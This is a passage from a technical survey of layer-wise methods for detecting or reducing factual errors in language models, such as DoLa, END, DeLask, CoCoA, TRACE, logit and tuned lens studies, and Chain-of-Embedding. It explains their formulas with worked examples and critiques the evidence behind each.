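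Chuang and colleagues checked this pattern on about 3,250 examples from a dataset that labels the names in news text. They recorded which even-numbered layer diverged most from the final one as LLaMA-7B processed each token. For 75.55% of the tokens outside names, this was layer 0, as one would expect if predictions gradually approach the final one. Layer 0 diverged most for only 35.56% of the tokens in names. A layer from 20 to 30 diverged most for 59% of them, compared with 22% of other tokens.

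This experiment compared types of words in existing text, scored with teacher forcing, and did not separate true statements from false ones. The result agrees with Rathi's finding that predictions stabilise later for proper nouns than for conjunctions. It also creates a problem for detection, because if LLaMA-7B had named the wrong Nigerian writer, it would still have had to produce a name, and the divergence could have been just as high. High late divergence therefore marks tokens that require factual recall, whether or not the recall succeeds.

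A score that detects only factual recall can still look like a good error detector. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, 300 of them in names and dates, and 60 of those 300 are false. Suppose also that divergence is always higher for names and dates than for other tokens, but is unrelated to whether a name or date is true. A false token then scores higher than all 700 ordinary tokens and, on average, half of the 240 true tokens in names and dates. The AUROC is (700 + 120) / 940, or about 0.87. But among names and dates alone the AUROC is 0.5, and if the detector flags all of them, four out of five warnings are false alarms.

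A useful test must therefore compare true and false answers of the same kind. Two later studies, TriLens and PARALLAX, directly test whether divergence detects errors. Most studies that followed DoLa instead changed how a model chooses its words and measured whether the answers improved.

### Decoders that reward or penalise late changes

Better answers from a decoder are only indirect evidence that the signal it uses can detect errors. The decoder compares possible continuations at the same point in a text, but a detector must compare finished answers to different questions. A decoder can also score higher for unrelated reasons, such as declining fewer questions.

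Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models*, follow DoLa in treating late change as a sign of factual knowledge. DoLa uses one early layer for all tokens, but their method, END, examines each candidate token separately. It takes the token's probability P_l(v) at each layer in a chosen range and divides it by the sum over those layers:

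r_l(v) = P_l(v) / Σ(i) P_i(v)

It then calculates the entropy of these shares and uses it to adjust the final probability:

E(v) = −Σ(l) r_l(v) · ln r_l(v)

adjusted score = P_final(v) · exp(−λ · E(v))

Wu and colleagues print the entropy without the minus sign, but their explanation requires it. The constant λ controls the strength of the adjustment. Suppose Canberra has probabilities of 0.01, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.36 at four layers, while Sydney has 0.40 at all four. Canberra's entropy is 0.43, because nearly all its probability comes from one layer, and Sydney's is 1.39. With λ = 1, the adjusted scores are about 0.23 for Canberra and 0.10 for Sydney.

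A sharp rise in a word's probability in the upper layers doesn't show that the word is correct. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, Llama 2 7B was about to write "Sun" in an answer about Sun Yat-sen, and the probabilities of Li, Ma, Lin and Chen also rose sharply in those layers. These surnames would probably have started a wrong name, so the rise distinguished names from other words without identifying the right one.

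END raised the TruthfulQA score of Llama 2 7B Chat from 39.41% to 61.20%. Much of the gain probably came from the model declining fewer questions, 5.51% instead of 20.32%. In the multiple-choice version, where declining isn't an option, accuracy rose only from 33.5% to 34.4%. Gains on ordinary factual questions were also modest, from 44.4% to 46.9% on TriviaQA. Wu and colleagues note that they have no clear definition of a factual token, and they don't test whether cross-layer entropy separates right answers from wrong ones.

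Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Decoder Layer Skipping*, start from nearly the opposite assumption. They argue that hallucinations tend to arise in the deeper layers, and their method, DeLask, weakens layers that reverse the direction of the previous change. It represents the change at layer j as the difference between two successive distributions and compares it with the change before:

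Δ_j = p_j − p_(j−1)

c_j = cosine similarity of Δ_j and Δ_(j−1)

Suppose the probabilities of Sydney, Canberra and Melbourne go from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) and then to (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The changes are (−0.3, 0.3, 0) and (0.2, −0.2, 0), which point in exactly opposite directions, so c is −1. The second change raises the probability of Sydney, the wrong city, but a reversal towards the right city could also give c = −1.

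When c_j falls below a threshold of −0.15, DeLask blends the layer's hidden state with the previous one:

new h_j = a · h_j + (1 − a) · h_(j−1), where a = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · c_j))

Li and colleagues intended stronger reversals to cause stronger corrections. With their best setting, β = 0.01, the strength of the correction hardly changes, because a is 0.4996 at the threshold and 0.4975 for a complete reversal. In practice, DeLask averages the two hidden states whenever c falls below the threshold.

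To justify the signal, Li and colleagues removed layers of LLaMA3-8B one at a time. Removing some of the deeper layers improved accuracy, and these layers tended to have negative values of c. This shows which layers harm performance over a whole dataset, but not whether a wrong answer has more reversals than a right one. The gains from DeLask were small. TruthfulQA multiple-choice accuracy rose from 39.72% to 41.74%, a difference of 16 or 17 questions, and the other four thresholds they tried there gave between 39.91% and 40.92%.

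A third decoder, CoCoA, penalises instability in the middle of the network. Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues (2026), in *Listen to the Layers*, expect a successfully recalled fact to have a stable representation there. Where several next tokens are plausible, CoCoA writes a short continuation from each one. It averages the hidden states over the continuation's tokens at each layer, which gives one vector H_j per layer, and computes the disagreement between neighbouring layers:

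D = (1/N) · Σ [1 − cos(H_j, H_(j+1))]

The sum runs over the middle third of the network, which has N layers. CoCoA's main version then chooses the continuation with the highest value of

ln p · (1 + α · D)

where p is the probability of the continuation and α sets the size of the penalty. With α = 1, a continuation with a log-probability of −2.0 and a disagreement of 0.5 scores −3.0. It loses to one with a log-probability of −2.2 and a disagreement of 0.2, which scores −2.64.

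On TruthfulQA, CoCoA raised the share of truthful and informative answers from Llama 3.1 8B from 37.81% to 50.20%. Setting α to zero, which removes the disagreement penalty, still gave 42.24%, so comparing whole continuations accounts for about a third of the improvement. It accounts for most of the improvement in truthfulness alone, which rose from 66% to 76.25% without the penalty and to 80% with it. Computing disagreement over all the layers gave 42.79% truthful and informative answers, barely better than with no penalty.

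Subbalakshmi and colleagues also compared the CoCoA scores of true and hallucinated answers directly, and found significant differences on both TruthfulQA and a set of 100 dialogue summaries, with p-values below 10⁻¹³. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but the two groups can still overlap heavily, and the effect on TruthfulQA was only medium-sized. The test also used the full CoCoA score, which includes the log-probability, so we can't tell from it how much the disagreement between layers contributes.

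DoLa boosts a token whose probability rises late, while DeLask may weaken the same rise if it reverses the previous change. Both methods improved scores on TruthfulQA, so a better score can't establish which interpretation of late change is right. DoLa's benefits also depend strongly on the model and the task, as the researchers behind the later decoders found when they used it as a baseline:

| Tested by | Model and task | Ordinary decoding | DoLa |
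|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Llama 2 7B chat, TruthfulQA | 39.4% | 49.0% |
| Wu and colleagues | Llama 2 7B chat, FACTOR expert questions | 64.8% | 47.9% |
| Subbalakshmi and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 37.8% | 44.1% |
| Subbalakshmi and colleagues | Qwen2.5 14B, Natural Questions | 48.3% | 39.0% |
| Li and colleagues | LLaMA3-8B, MMLU | 65.3% | 61.4% |
| Li and colleagues | LLaMA3-8B, CoQA | 67.4% | 62.9% |

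Some of these losses may come from the settings used for DoLa. For example, Subbalakshmi and colleagues always contrasted the final layer with layers in the upper half of the network, while DoLa's inventors chose the range of layers for each task, often the lower ones. Still, LLaMA3-8B did worse with DoLa than with ordinary decoding on all nine measures that Li and colleagues report.

### Scores tested as warnings

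Two other studies tested their scores on right and wrong answers without changing how the model writes. Brothers, Tien and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference*, measured how quickly the prediction converges on the token that the model finally chooses. If that token is y, the cross-entropy at layer l is

CE(l) = −ln p_l(y)

In one experiment, GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers, was given the beginnings of 330 English idioms and asked for the last word. The curves of cross-entropy across layers were visibly different for right and wrong completions. The score for separating them had an AUROC of 0.92, but it used only the last layer, where the cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the model's highest probability. It averaged 0.43 for right completions and 1.91 for wrong ones, equivalent to probabilities of about 0.65 and 0.15.

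The result therefore strongly supports using final confidence to detect wrong idioms, but it gives no evidence that the earlier layers add anything. Brothers and colleagues also tried measuring the distance from the model's full final distribution. This distance is zero at the last layer for every answer. They preferred the first version because it also penalises an uncertain final prediction.

A correct prediction can change late and have low confidence, as with the idiom "never mind". Given only the word "never", GPT-2 XL had "theless" as its top token through most of the network. This changed to "forget" at layer 43, to a comma at layer 47 and to "mind" at the last layer, with a probability of only about 3%. Many words can follow "never", so the model's uncertainty reflected the open-ended prompt more than a lack of knowledge. In a passage about Alan Turing, the cross-entropy rose at false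 dates and places, but also where many continuations were possible. Brothers and colleagues say that their score can't separate uncertainty due to missing knowledge from uncertainty due to an open-ended prompt, and that it would miss an error the model makes confidently.

Kim, Lamb and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency*, use all the layers and focus on questions about a supplied passage. Their score measures how much the passage helps the model predict the words of the question. At each layer, they decode the predictions with the logit lens and compute the average number of bits needed for each question token, with and without the passage. They then add up the differences:

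LI = Σ(l) [ H_l(question) − H_l(question given passage) ]

If the question takes 6 bits per token at some layer without the passage and 4.5 bits with it, that layer adds 1.5 bits to the total. A low total is meant to indicate that the passage doesn't contain the answer and the model may make one up. On three datasets with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, LI separated the two kinds better than several established measures of uncertainty, including one that samples many answers and compares their meanings. LI takes little more computation than processing the passage and question once.

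LI is calculated from the question, so it's the same for every answer the model might give. It can indicate that a question is risky but can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Kim and colleagues did find higher scores for questions the model got right. In 100 examples with the added prompt "Are you certain about the answer?", LI averaged 0.467 for correct responses to answerable questions and 0.509 for correct responses to unanswerable ones, compared with 0.019 and −0.058 for incorrect responses.

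However, the scores depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. Without an added instruction, they averaged between −4 and −5 on the same dataset. With "Is this question answerable?" added, the averages over 100 examples were nearly identical for answerable (0.322) and unanswerable (0.321) questions. A user would probably need to set a new threshold whenever the prompt changes.

Kim and colleagues also compared LI with probes on a single layer. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, LI was right 74.78% of the time, compared with 51.78% for the last layer and 26.14% for the first. On Natural Questions, the figures were 55.93%, 55.23% and 17.04%. The first-layer baseline seems flawed, because if each question is either answerable or unanswerable, reversing its outputs on Natural Questions would make it right 82.96% of the time, far more often than LI. The comparison also leaves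 out the middle layers, where probes usually work best.

### Truthful answers at different depths

All these methods use a fixed rule about which layers or changes to trust. Ranade (2026), in *TRACE*, argues that no such rule can work for every question, because intermediate layers are not consistently more or less truthful than the final layer. Ranade tracked the scores of supplied answers from layer to layer. For a question about whether a gin and tonic and a Paloma are both based on tequila, the answer that Ranade counts as truthful scored highest through almost the whole network, but another answer overtook it in the last layers. For a question about what cats ask for by name, the truthful answer, that cats can't ask, rose to the top only at an intermediate layer. Several false answers scored close to it throughout, and "catnip" scored highest at the end.

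TRACE chooses among three corrections. It first computes every candidate answer's average log-probability per token at each layer. From these scores, it estimates whether the competition between the candidates varies along one direction or several, using

d = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

where the λ_i measure how much the scores vary along each independent direction. If only one λ is above zero, d is 1. If two are equal and the rest are zero, d is 2.

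When d is above 1.0015, TRACE finds the layer that ranks the candidates most decisively and uses that layer's ranking if the final layer is uncertain enough. In other cases, the correction depends on a number calculated from the model's weights. For nine of the fifteen models Ranade tested, TRACE combines information from several layers into a second set of scores, and either adopts these or moves the final scores away from them. For the other six, it uses the scores from layer 0 when the final layer has low confidence.

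With the same settings throughout, TRACE improved accuracy for all fifteen models on all three benchmarks, by an average of 12.26 percentage points. When Ranade applied the correction for several directions to every question, average accuracy fell by 3.08 points, and 25 of the 45 combinations of model and benchmark got worse. This supports his argument that a correction that helps on some questions can reduce accuracy on others.

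The size of the gains is weaker evidence about what information the layers contain. At layer 0, attention has not yet brought in any information from the question, and each prediction depends only on the previous token. A candidate's score at this layer can reflect its wording but not whether it answers the question. Yet for Phi-4-Reasoning, returning to layer 0 raised accuracy at identifying which of two summaries was faithful from 26% to 56%. The original accuracy was so low that random guessing would have raised it to about 50%.

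TRACE also needs a list of candidate answers to compare, which a detector monitoring a model's own text doesn't have. In one of Ranade's examples, the 40-layer Qwen3-14B favoured the truthful candidate at every layer until the last, where it switched to "21 years old". A detector that flags late switches would have caught that error, but it would also have flagged GPT-2 XL's correct switch to "mind" at its last layer.

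## The same fact asked in different words

A change in the last layers can produce either a right or a wrong answer, as it did with GPT-2 XL's "mind" and Qwen3-14B's "21 years old", so a detector's value depends on how often each happens. Answers to different questions are hard to compare, because the questions a model gets wrong tend to be harder or about less familiar subjects. Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, avoided much of this problem by asking for each fact in several wordings and comparing a wording that the model answered correctly with one that it answered wrongly.

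The facts come from COUNTERFACT, a dataset of subject, relation and object triples, such as (Isaac Barrow, field of work, mathematics). For each of 24 relations, Jiang and colleagues wrote three or four templates that stop just before the object, then filled in the subjects to get more than 30,000 prompts. They ran these through Llama 2 7B Chat, which has 32 layers, using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. They counted an answer as correct if the object appeared within the first ten tokens.

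The model answered correctly when the prompt was "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of". When the prompt was "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is", it continued with "not clear from the provided biographical information". Jiang and colleagues call such a failure a known-fact hallucination, because the model's other answer indicates that it has stored the fact. They followed three tokens through the layers at the last position of the prompt:

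- the right answer in the prompt that the model answered correctly ("mathematics" in the first prompt)
- the right answer in the prompt that it answered wrongly ("mathematics" in the second prompt)
- the first token of the wrong answer ("not" in the second prompt)

### Missed and overturned answers

Jiang and colleagues used the logit lens to rank these tokens at every layer before the output. For each relation, they took the highest share of prompts in which the token ranked first at any one layer, and averaged these shares over the relations. They did the same for the top five ranks:

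| Token | Ranked first | Ranked in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, when the model gave it | 77.57% | 93.21% |
| Right answer, when the model missed it | 31.28% | 56.71% |
| Wrong answer, when the model gave it | 68.04% | 92.70% |

In most failures, then, the right answer didn't rank first at an intermediate layer. The share in which it did at some point could be higher than 31%, because it may rank first at different layers in different prompts. Jiang and colleagues conclude that known-fact hallucinations mainly come from failed recall. In the Barrow example, the probability of "mathematics" stayed low at every layer after the second wording.

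The remaining failures, about three in ten, fit the idea of a late flip better. The right answer ranked first at an intermediate layer but later lost that rank. In one case, the right answer was about as probable in the middle layers as it was with the successful wording, but later layers made it less probable. Jiang and colleagues calculated how much each part of a layer raised or lowered a token's score. In failures, the feed-forward parts near the end of the network lowered the right answer's score and strongly raised the wrong one's.

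*Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (2024) draws a similar distinction. In one kind of error, the feed-forward parts of the early and middle layers retrieve too little information about the answer. In the other, they retrieve enough, but attention in the upper layers fails to select the right answer. A detector that looks for an abandoned right answer could catch only the second kind. Even the 31% may be too high for errors in general, since Jiang and colleagues studied facts that the model could recall in at least one wording.

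### What the two lenses show

Wrong answers appear earlier with the tuned lens than with the logit lens. With the tuned lens, the probability of right answers started near zero and rose steeply around layer 20, while wrong answers had a noticeable probability before then, and in the Barrow example from the first layer. With the logit lens, right answers became visible once the model had retrieved them and stayed visible, but wrong answers appeared only in the last two layers.

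A wrong answer therefore appears as a late flip under the logit lens and as an early prediction under the other lens, although both decode the same hidden states. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model predicts the wrong answer early, without the usual retrieval step, and converts it into the final layer's format only at the end. On this reading, the late flip is a change in how the network encodes an answer that has stayed the same for many layers.

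Word frequency may explain part of the disagreement. Jiang and colleagues sorted 204 errors by hand and found that 109 named a wrong entity, 38 expressed uncertainty and 57 were irrelevant. Many of the other 95 probably began with a common word, such as the "not" in "not clear". Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that such words dominate the tuned lens's early predictions. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top tokens at the first layer were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with about 33% at the final layer.

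Gupta and colleagues also found that the logit lens greatly underestimates the probability of frequent tokens in early layers. A wrong answer that begins with "not" would therefore appear early through the tuned lens and late through the logit lens, regardless of how the model processed the fact. This can't explain errors that begin with a name, but Jiang and colleagues don't show separate curves for those errors and the ones that begin with a frequent word.

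In a smaller comparison, Gupta and colleagues used the language model Gemini 2.5 to pick out the wrong answers that stated a fact. When Pythia-6.9B answered correctly, the first token of a multi-token answer emerged at about layer 25, compared with layer 15 for a single-token answer. Among the wrong answers, multi-token ones didn't need more layers on average. The researchers hypothesize that recalling a wrong fact takes less work, which would agree with Jiang and colleagues' early guesses. They don't test whether this difference could be used to detect hallucinations.

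The ranking table also gives a minimum for how often the top token changes in the last layer. At any earlier layer, right answers ranked first in at most 77.57% of prompts, so in at least 22% of successes a different token ranked first just before the last layer. For wrong answers, the minimum is 32%. If these were the exact figures and right and wrong answers were equally common, a detector that flagged every last-layer change would catch 32% of the errors, and 59% of its warnings would be correct, compared with 50% for random warnings.

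### Classifying the probability curve

Jiang and colleagues' detector uses the whole curve, so it can pick up more than a flip. It takes the first token y that the model writes and records its probability at each of the 32 layers:

curve = ( p_1(y), p_2(y), …, p_32(y) )

A support vector machine then learns a boundary between the curves of right and wrong answers, placing it so that the gap to the nearest examples on either side is as wide as possible. With a linear boundary, the classifier computes a weighted sum of the 32 probabilities and checks whether it exceeds a threshold. Training requires labelled answers, but afterwards the detector doesn't need to know the right answer. The researchers tested curves from each lens separately and both curves joined end to end:

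| Model | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 83.9% | 85.4% | 87.9% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 84.9% | 84.0% | 87.8% |
| OPT-6.7B | 85.6% | 85.8% | 86.5% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 82.4% | 76.4% | 82.2% |

The accuracies show that the curves carry useful information, but not that the classifier needs the earlier layers. The curve includes the final layer, where Jiang and colleagues observe that wrong answers tend not to reach a high probability. Their table has no result for a classifier that uses the final probability alone. It also doesn't give the proportion of wrong answers, which matters because always predicting "wrong" would be 70% accurate if 70% of the answers were wrong.

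Jiang and colleagues call the classifier linear but report using the default settings of SVC, a class in the scikit-learn library. By default, SVC fits a curved boundary, so the published accuracies may come from a more flexible classifier than the one they describe.

The way they divided the data is a larger concern. They shuffled all the curves and set aside 20% for testing, and they describe no step to keep wordings of one fact together. If a fact has four wordings and one is in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other three is in the training set is

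1 − 0.2³ = 0.992

This overlap may matter little, because the classifier receives only probabilities and different wordings of a known fact can have different labels. Overlap between templates seems more serious. Fewer than 100 templates produced all the prompts, so nearly every template must occur in both sets. If one question form often leads the model to say that something is unclear, and such replies have a distinctive curve, the classifier can do well by recognising those replies. Holding out whole relations would show how much of the accuracy remains on new kinds of question.

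### Tracking true and false

Lee and Yoshinaga divided the data more strictly in *Lightweight Hallucination Detection via Semantic Token-Group Logit Trajectories*, a paper from the March 2026 meeting of Japan's Association for Natural Language Processing. They used Azaria and Mitchell's true and false statements and held out one topic at a time, as Azaria and Mitchell did. They asked six Llama and Qwen models whether each statement was true or false.

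Their features come from six groups of tokens, one each for "True", "Yes", "Correct", "False", "No" and "Incorrect". Each group includes variants in spelling and spacing, such as "TRUE" and "true". At each layer, they average the logits of the tokens in a group:

z_l(G) = (1/|G|) · Σ z_l(t), summed over the tokens t in group G

This gives six numbers per layer, or 192 for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. A small neural network takes these numbers, from the first layer up to a chosen one, and estimates whether the statement is true. Lee and Yoshinaga compared it with SAPLMA, the single-layer probe, using the same network design for both and the best-performing layer for SAPLMA:

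| Model | Model's own answer | Single-layer probe | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50.8% | 75.0% | 73.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.9% | 86.7% | 86.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.0% | 90.5% | 90.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 82.9% | 88.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 89.7% | 91.3% | 90.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.1% | 90.8% | 89.9% |

The trajectory classifier did better than the probe for one model, by 0.2 percentage points, and worse for the other five. The trajectories do compress the information well, since the probe reads 4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B. But always accepting that model's answer was already 90.0% accurate, so the trajectory classifier added less than a percentage point.

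Lee and Yoshinaga also compared the trajectories of right and wrong answers. When Llama 3.2 3B was right, the chosen group of words rose quickly to the top and the opposing group fell well behind. When it was wrong, the gap was narrower and the opposing group's rank varied more from statement to statement. This fits the idea that errors have less stable trajectories, though a narrow gap at the end also indicates low final confidence.

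A pattern in the models' predictions would mislead a detector that simply counts flips. Words such as "True" tended to rise earlier than words such as "False", whether or not the statement was true, so the models usually had to suppress an early lean towards "True" to reject a false statement. Correctly rejecting a false statement would therefore involve more flips than wrongly accepting it. The experiment covers only supplied statements with a one-word verdict, and Lee and Yoshinaga leave open-ended answers to future work.

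### Right answers overturned by false examples

The clearest cases of late layers changing a right answer to a wrong one come from prompts that contain errors. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models labelled examples followed by a new item to classify. The labels were all correct in some prompts and systematically wrong in others, for example with every positive review labelled negative and every negative review labelled positive. They tested 11 models on 14 datasets, which covered tasks such as classifying sentiment, hate speech and news topics.

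Halawi and colleagues decoded the answer at every layer with the logit lens. In tasks with two labels, they counted a label as the prediction when its probability was above its median for the dataset, to correct for a general preference for one label. In the early layers, accuracy was similar with correct and false examples. In GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. Accuracy then kept rising with correct examples and fell with false ones.

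With false examples, removing everything after layer 16 raised GPT-J's average accuracy from 37.4% to 47.7%. So at least 10% of its answers were right at layer 16 but wrong at the end, and more if other answers changed from wrong to right. With correct examples, removing the same layers lowered accuracy from 65.5% to 64.0%. The gain with false examples was only 2.7 percentage points in GPT2-XL and 0.9 in GPT-NeoX, where each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points. In Llama 2 7B, stopping at layer 19 beat the full model on all 14 datasets.

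Attention causes most of this damage in GPT-J. Removing only the late attention parts raised accuracy to 47.6%, while removing only the late feed-forward parts left it at 38.0%. Halawi and colleagues traced much of the effect to five attention heads (separate units within attention) that attend to earlier examples of the same class and copy their labels. Removing them, about 1% of the heads, narrowed the gap between correct and false prompts by an average of 38.9%.

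Jiang and colleagues blame the feed-forward parts instead, but the two findings needn't conflict. Halawi and colleagues put false information in the prompt, where attention could copy it, whereas the prompts in the experiment with reworded facts contained no false answer. A trajectory typical of one kind of error may therefore be rare in the other.

The false examples also make "wrong" somewhat ambiguous, because a model that reverses the labels is following the pattern in its prompt. To check whether the labels' meaning mattered, Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B". The late decline remained, but early layers no longer did better than chance. They also saw late declines when all the examples were labeled correctly. In that case, stopping at the layer where the curves separate improved performance on most of the datasets across all the models.

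A user's mistaken opinion can have a similar effect. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), the user's wrong answer became dominant at about layer 19. But the model never strongly preferred the right answer when the prompt contained the opinion, so the late layers had less to overturn.

Evidence from models that process images or sound is mixed on how typical late flips are. *Revealing Perception and Generation Dynamics in LVLMs* (2025) includes a case in which the correct word, "behind", ranked first in the intermediate layers, but the final layer switched to "ahead". Such examples show only that the switch can happen. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) reports that hallucinations seldom originate in the final layer alone and more often develop gradually.

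*Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) made a comparison similar to Jiang and colleagues', using 73 clips that a model interpreted correctly from the sound but wrongly from a text caption. The wrong concept typically became dominant at about the depth where right answers first emerge, and it stayed dominant through the final layer. A detector that looks only for answers that change in the late layers would miss such errors.

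### Late changes that correct an answer

Late layers also turn wrong answers into right ones. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, looked for the layer at which the eventual answer to a multiple-choice question makes its largest average jump in rank. They tested 100 questions from each of four datasets. Before this layer, accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing. The table compares accuracy at an intermediate layer with final accuracy for some of their results and those of Halawi and colleagues:

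| Study | Model and task | Layer | Accuracy there | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halawi and colleagues | GPT-J, false examples | 16 | 47.7% | 37.4% |
| Halawi and colleagues | GPT-J, correct examples | 16 | 64.0% | 65.5% |
| Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal | Llama 3.1 8B, QASC (science) | 18 | 59% | 74% |
| Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal | Llama 3.1 8B, SuperGPQA (graduate level) | 23 | 41% | 32% |
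| Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal | Qwen3 4B, CommonsenseQA | 25 | 87% | 86% |

For the Qwen, Llama and Granite models, final accuracy was higher than accuracy at the intermediate layer in ten of twelve combinations of model and dataset, and lower in two. This means the later layers usually corrected more answers than they spoiled on ordinary questions. These are net changes, so the rise of 15 points on QASC could mean that the later layers corrected 15 of every 100 answers and spoiled none, or that they corrected 20 and spoiled five.

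Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, studied the correcting kind of flip more directly. Each test consists of two contexts, a and b, that differ only in a detail such as a negation, which reverses the right answer. At each layer, Deng measures how far one candidate answer leads the other in each context, and subtracts:

D(l) = lead in context a − lead in context b

Suppose "yes" should win after "The rope is safe" and lose after "The rope is not safe". If "yes" leads by 3 logits in the first context and by 4 in the second, D is 3 − 4 = −1. The negation has increased the lead of "yes" when it should have reduced it. Deng calls such a reversal in the middle layers a wrong-dip, and finds it in models that get at least 97% of the pairs right at the final layer.

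To test whether the late layers made the correction, Deng weakened or removed what the last 15% of the layers add to the hidden state. In a task about who did what to whom, a 7B Qwen model then changed its answer on 29.3% of the pairs with the largest dips, compared with 3.4% of those with the smallest. A detector of late flips would flag these answers, although the full model gets them right.

Deng's results also depend heavily on the method used to read the hidden states. In Llama-3-8B, almost all of the apparent reversal came from the logit lens, which showed an average dip of 0.72. When Deng instead transplanted the intermediate hidden state into a neutral prompt and let the model continue from there, the dip was only 0.023.

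*MechLens* (Gao, 2026) measured how often the first token of the correct answer to a TruthfulQA question was missing from a model's top ten predictions at every layer before the last. This happened in about 27% of questions for Mistral-7B, 85.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and 93.4% for Pythia-6.9B. These figures can't serve as a rate of late corrections, because they combine answers that enter the top ten only at the final layer with answers that never enter it. Many of Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers probably never entered the top ten, since the model chose the correct answer in only 22% of the multiple-choice questions.

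Arithmetic signs allow a cleaner comparison because the right and wrong answers are each a single plus or minus. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) examined long calculations in which five models wrote one wrong sign and did the rest correctly. They replayed each model's solution and found the layer where the sign it wrote led the other sign by the most. For wrong signs, this layer was in the last quarter of the network in 72% to 97% of cases for determinants, depending on the model, and in 70% to 100% for integration by parts.

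Correct signs peaked as late as wrong ones, except in Gemma on determinants, where only 36% of correct signs peaked that late. Gemma's difference between correct and wrong signs disappeared on integration by parts. On simple subtractions, which the models almost always got right, four of the five models still peaked in the last quarter. For most of these models, a detector that flagged late decisions would flag nearly as many correct signs as wrong ones.

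## Chain-of-Embedding and the path of hidden states

Deng found in Llama-3-8B that whether a prediction seems to change late can depend on the lens that decodes it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-Free LLM Self-Evaluation* with a method that does not decode the hidden states. Chain-of-Embedding (CoE) treats them as points in space and measures the path that connects them from the first layer to the last. It needs no training and only one answer per question. Once the model has written the answer, the score takes about a millisecond to compute.

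### Step length and angle

CoE first averages the hidden states of the answer's T tokens, which gives one vector for each layer:

h_l = (1/T) · Σ z_l(t), summed over the tokens t

Here z_l(t) is the hidden state of token t after layer l. The path starts at h_0, the average before the first layer, and ends at h_L, the average after the last. For each pair of neighbouring layers, CoE computes a step length and an angle:

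M_l = ‖h_(l+1) − h_l‖

A_l = arccos( cosine similarity of h_l and h_(l+1) )

The step length is the Euclidean distance between the two points. The angle is measured at the origin, between the vectors to those points, and differs from the angle at which the path bends.

Some answers start and end farther apart than others. To allow for this, CoE divides each step length by M_total, the direct distance from h_0 to h_L, and each angle by A_total, the angle between h_0 and h_L. The first of its two scores subtracts the scaled angles from the scaled lengths:

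CoE-R = (1/L) · Σ [ M_l / M_total − A_l / A_total ]

Wang and colleagues treat a high score as evidence that the answer is correct. Suppose a model has two layers and its hidden states have only two entries, with the path (1, 0), (2, 2), (0, 3). Both steps have a length of √5, or about 2.24, and the direct distance is √10, or about 3.16. Both angles are 45°, and the angle from first to last is 90°:

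CoE-R = ½ · [ (2.24 + 2.24)/3.16 − (45 + 45)/90 ] = ½ · (1.41 − 1) ≈ 0.21

If the path instead runs straight through (0.5, 1.5), its steps add up to the direct distance and its angles add up to 90°, so the score is 0. The detour therefore counts in favour of the answer.

The second score, CoE-C, represents each step as an arrow in a plane. The arrow has the scaled length m_l = M_l / M_total and points in the direction A_l. CoE-C is the length of the average arrow:

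CoE-C = (1/L) · √[ (Σ m_l · cos A_l)² + (Σ m_l · sin A_l)² ]

The next table gives both scores for four paths from (1, 0) to (0, 3) that differ only in the middle point. The second column is the sum of the scaled lengths, and the third is the sum of the scaled angles.

| Middle point | Scaled length | Scaled angle | CoE-R | CoE-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1.5) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.45 |
| (2, 2) | 1.41 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
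| (4, 4) | 2.88 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.44 |
| (2, −2) | 2.41 | 2.00 | 0.21 | 0.92 |

The points (2, 2) and (4, 4) lie in the same direction from the origin, but (4, 4) is twice as far away, and this difference alone raises CoE-R from 0.21 to 0.94. The logit lens would decode the same words from both points, because its normalisation removes the vector's length. CoE can therefore change a lot while the decoded prediction stays the same.

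The path through (2, −2) is much longer than the path through (2, 2), but it first turns away from its destination. The larger angle cancels the extra length in CoE-R but not in CoE-C, where adding the same amount to every angle rotates all the arrows together and leaves the length of their average unchanged. CoE-C therefore penalises differences between angles more than large angles. Wang and colleagues argue that a larger angle nearly always lowers the score in practice, but this depends on how the angles are distributed.

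### Longer detours and smaller angles

Wang and colleagues chose the signs in these formulas after comparing correct and wrong answers from Qwen2-7B on competition mathematics (MATH), university-level theorems (TheoremQA), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading comprehension (Belebele). On all four benchmarks, correct answers had longer scaled paths but smaller scaled angles than wrong ones.

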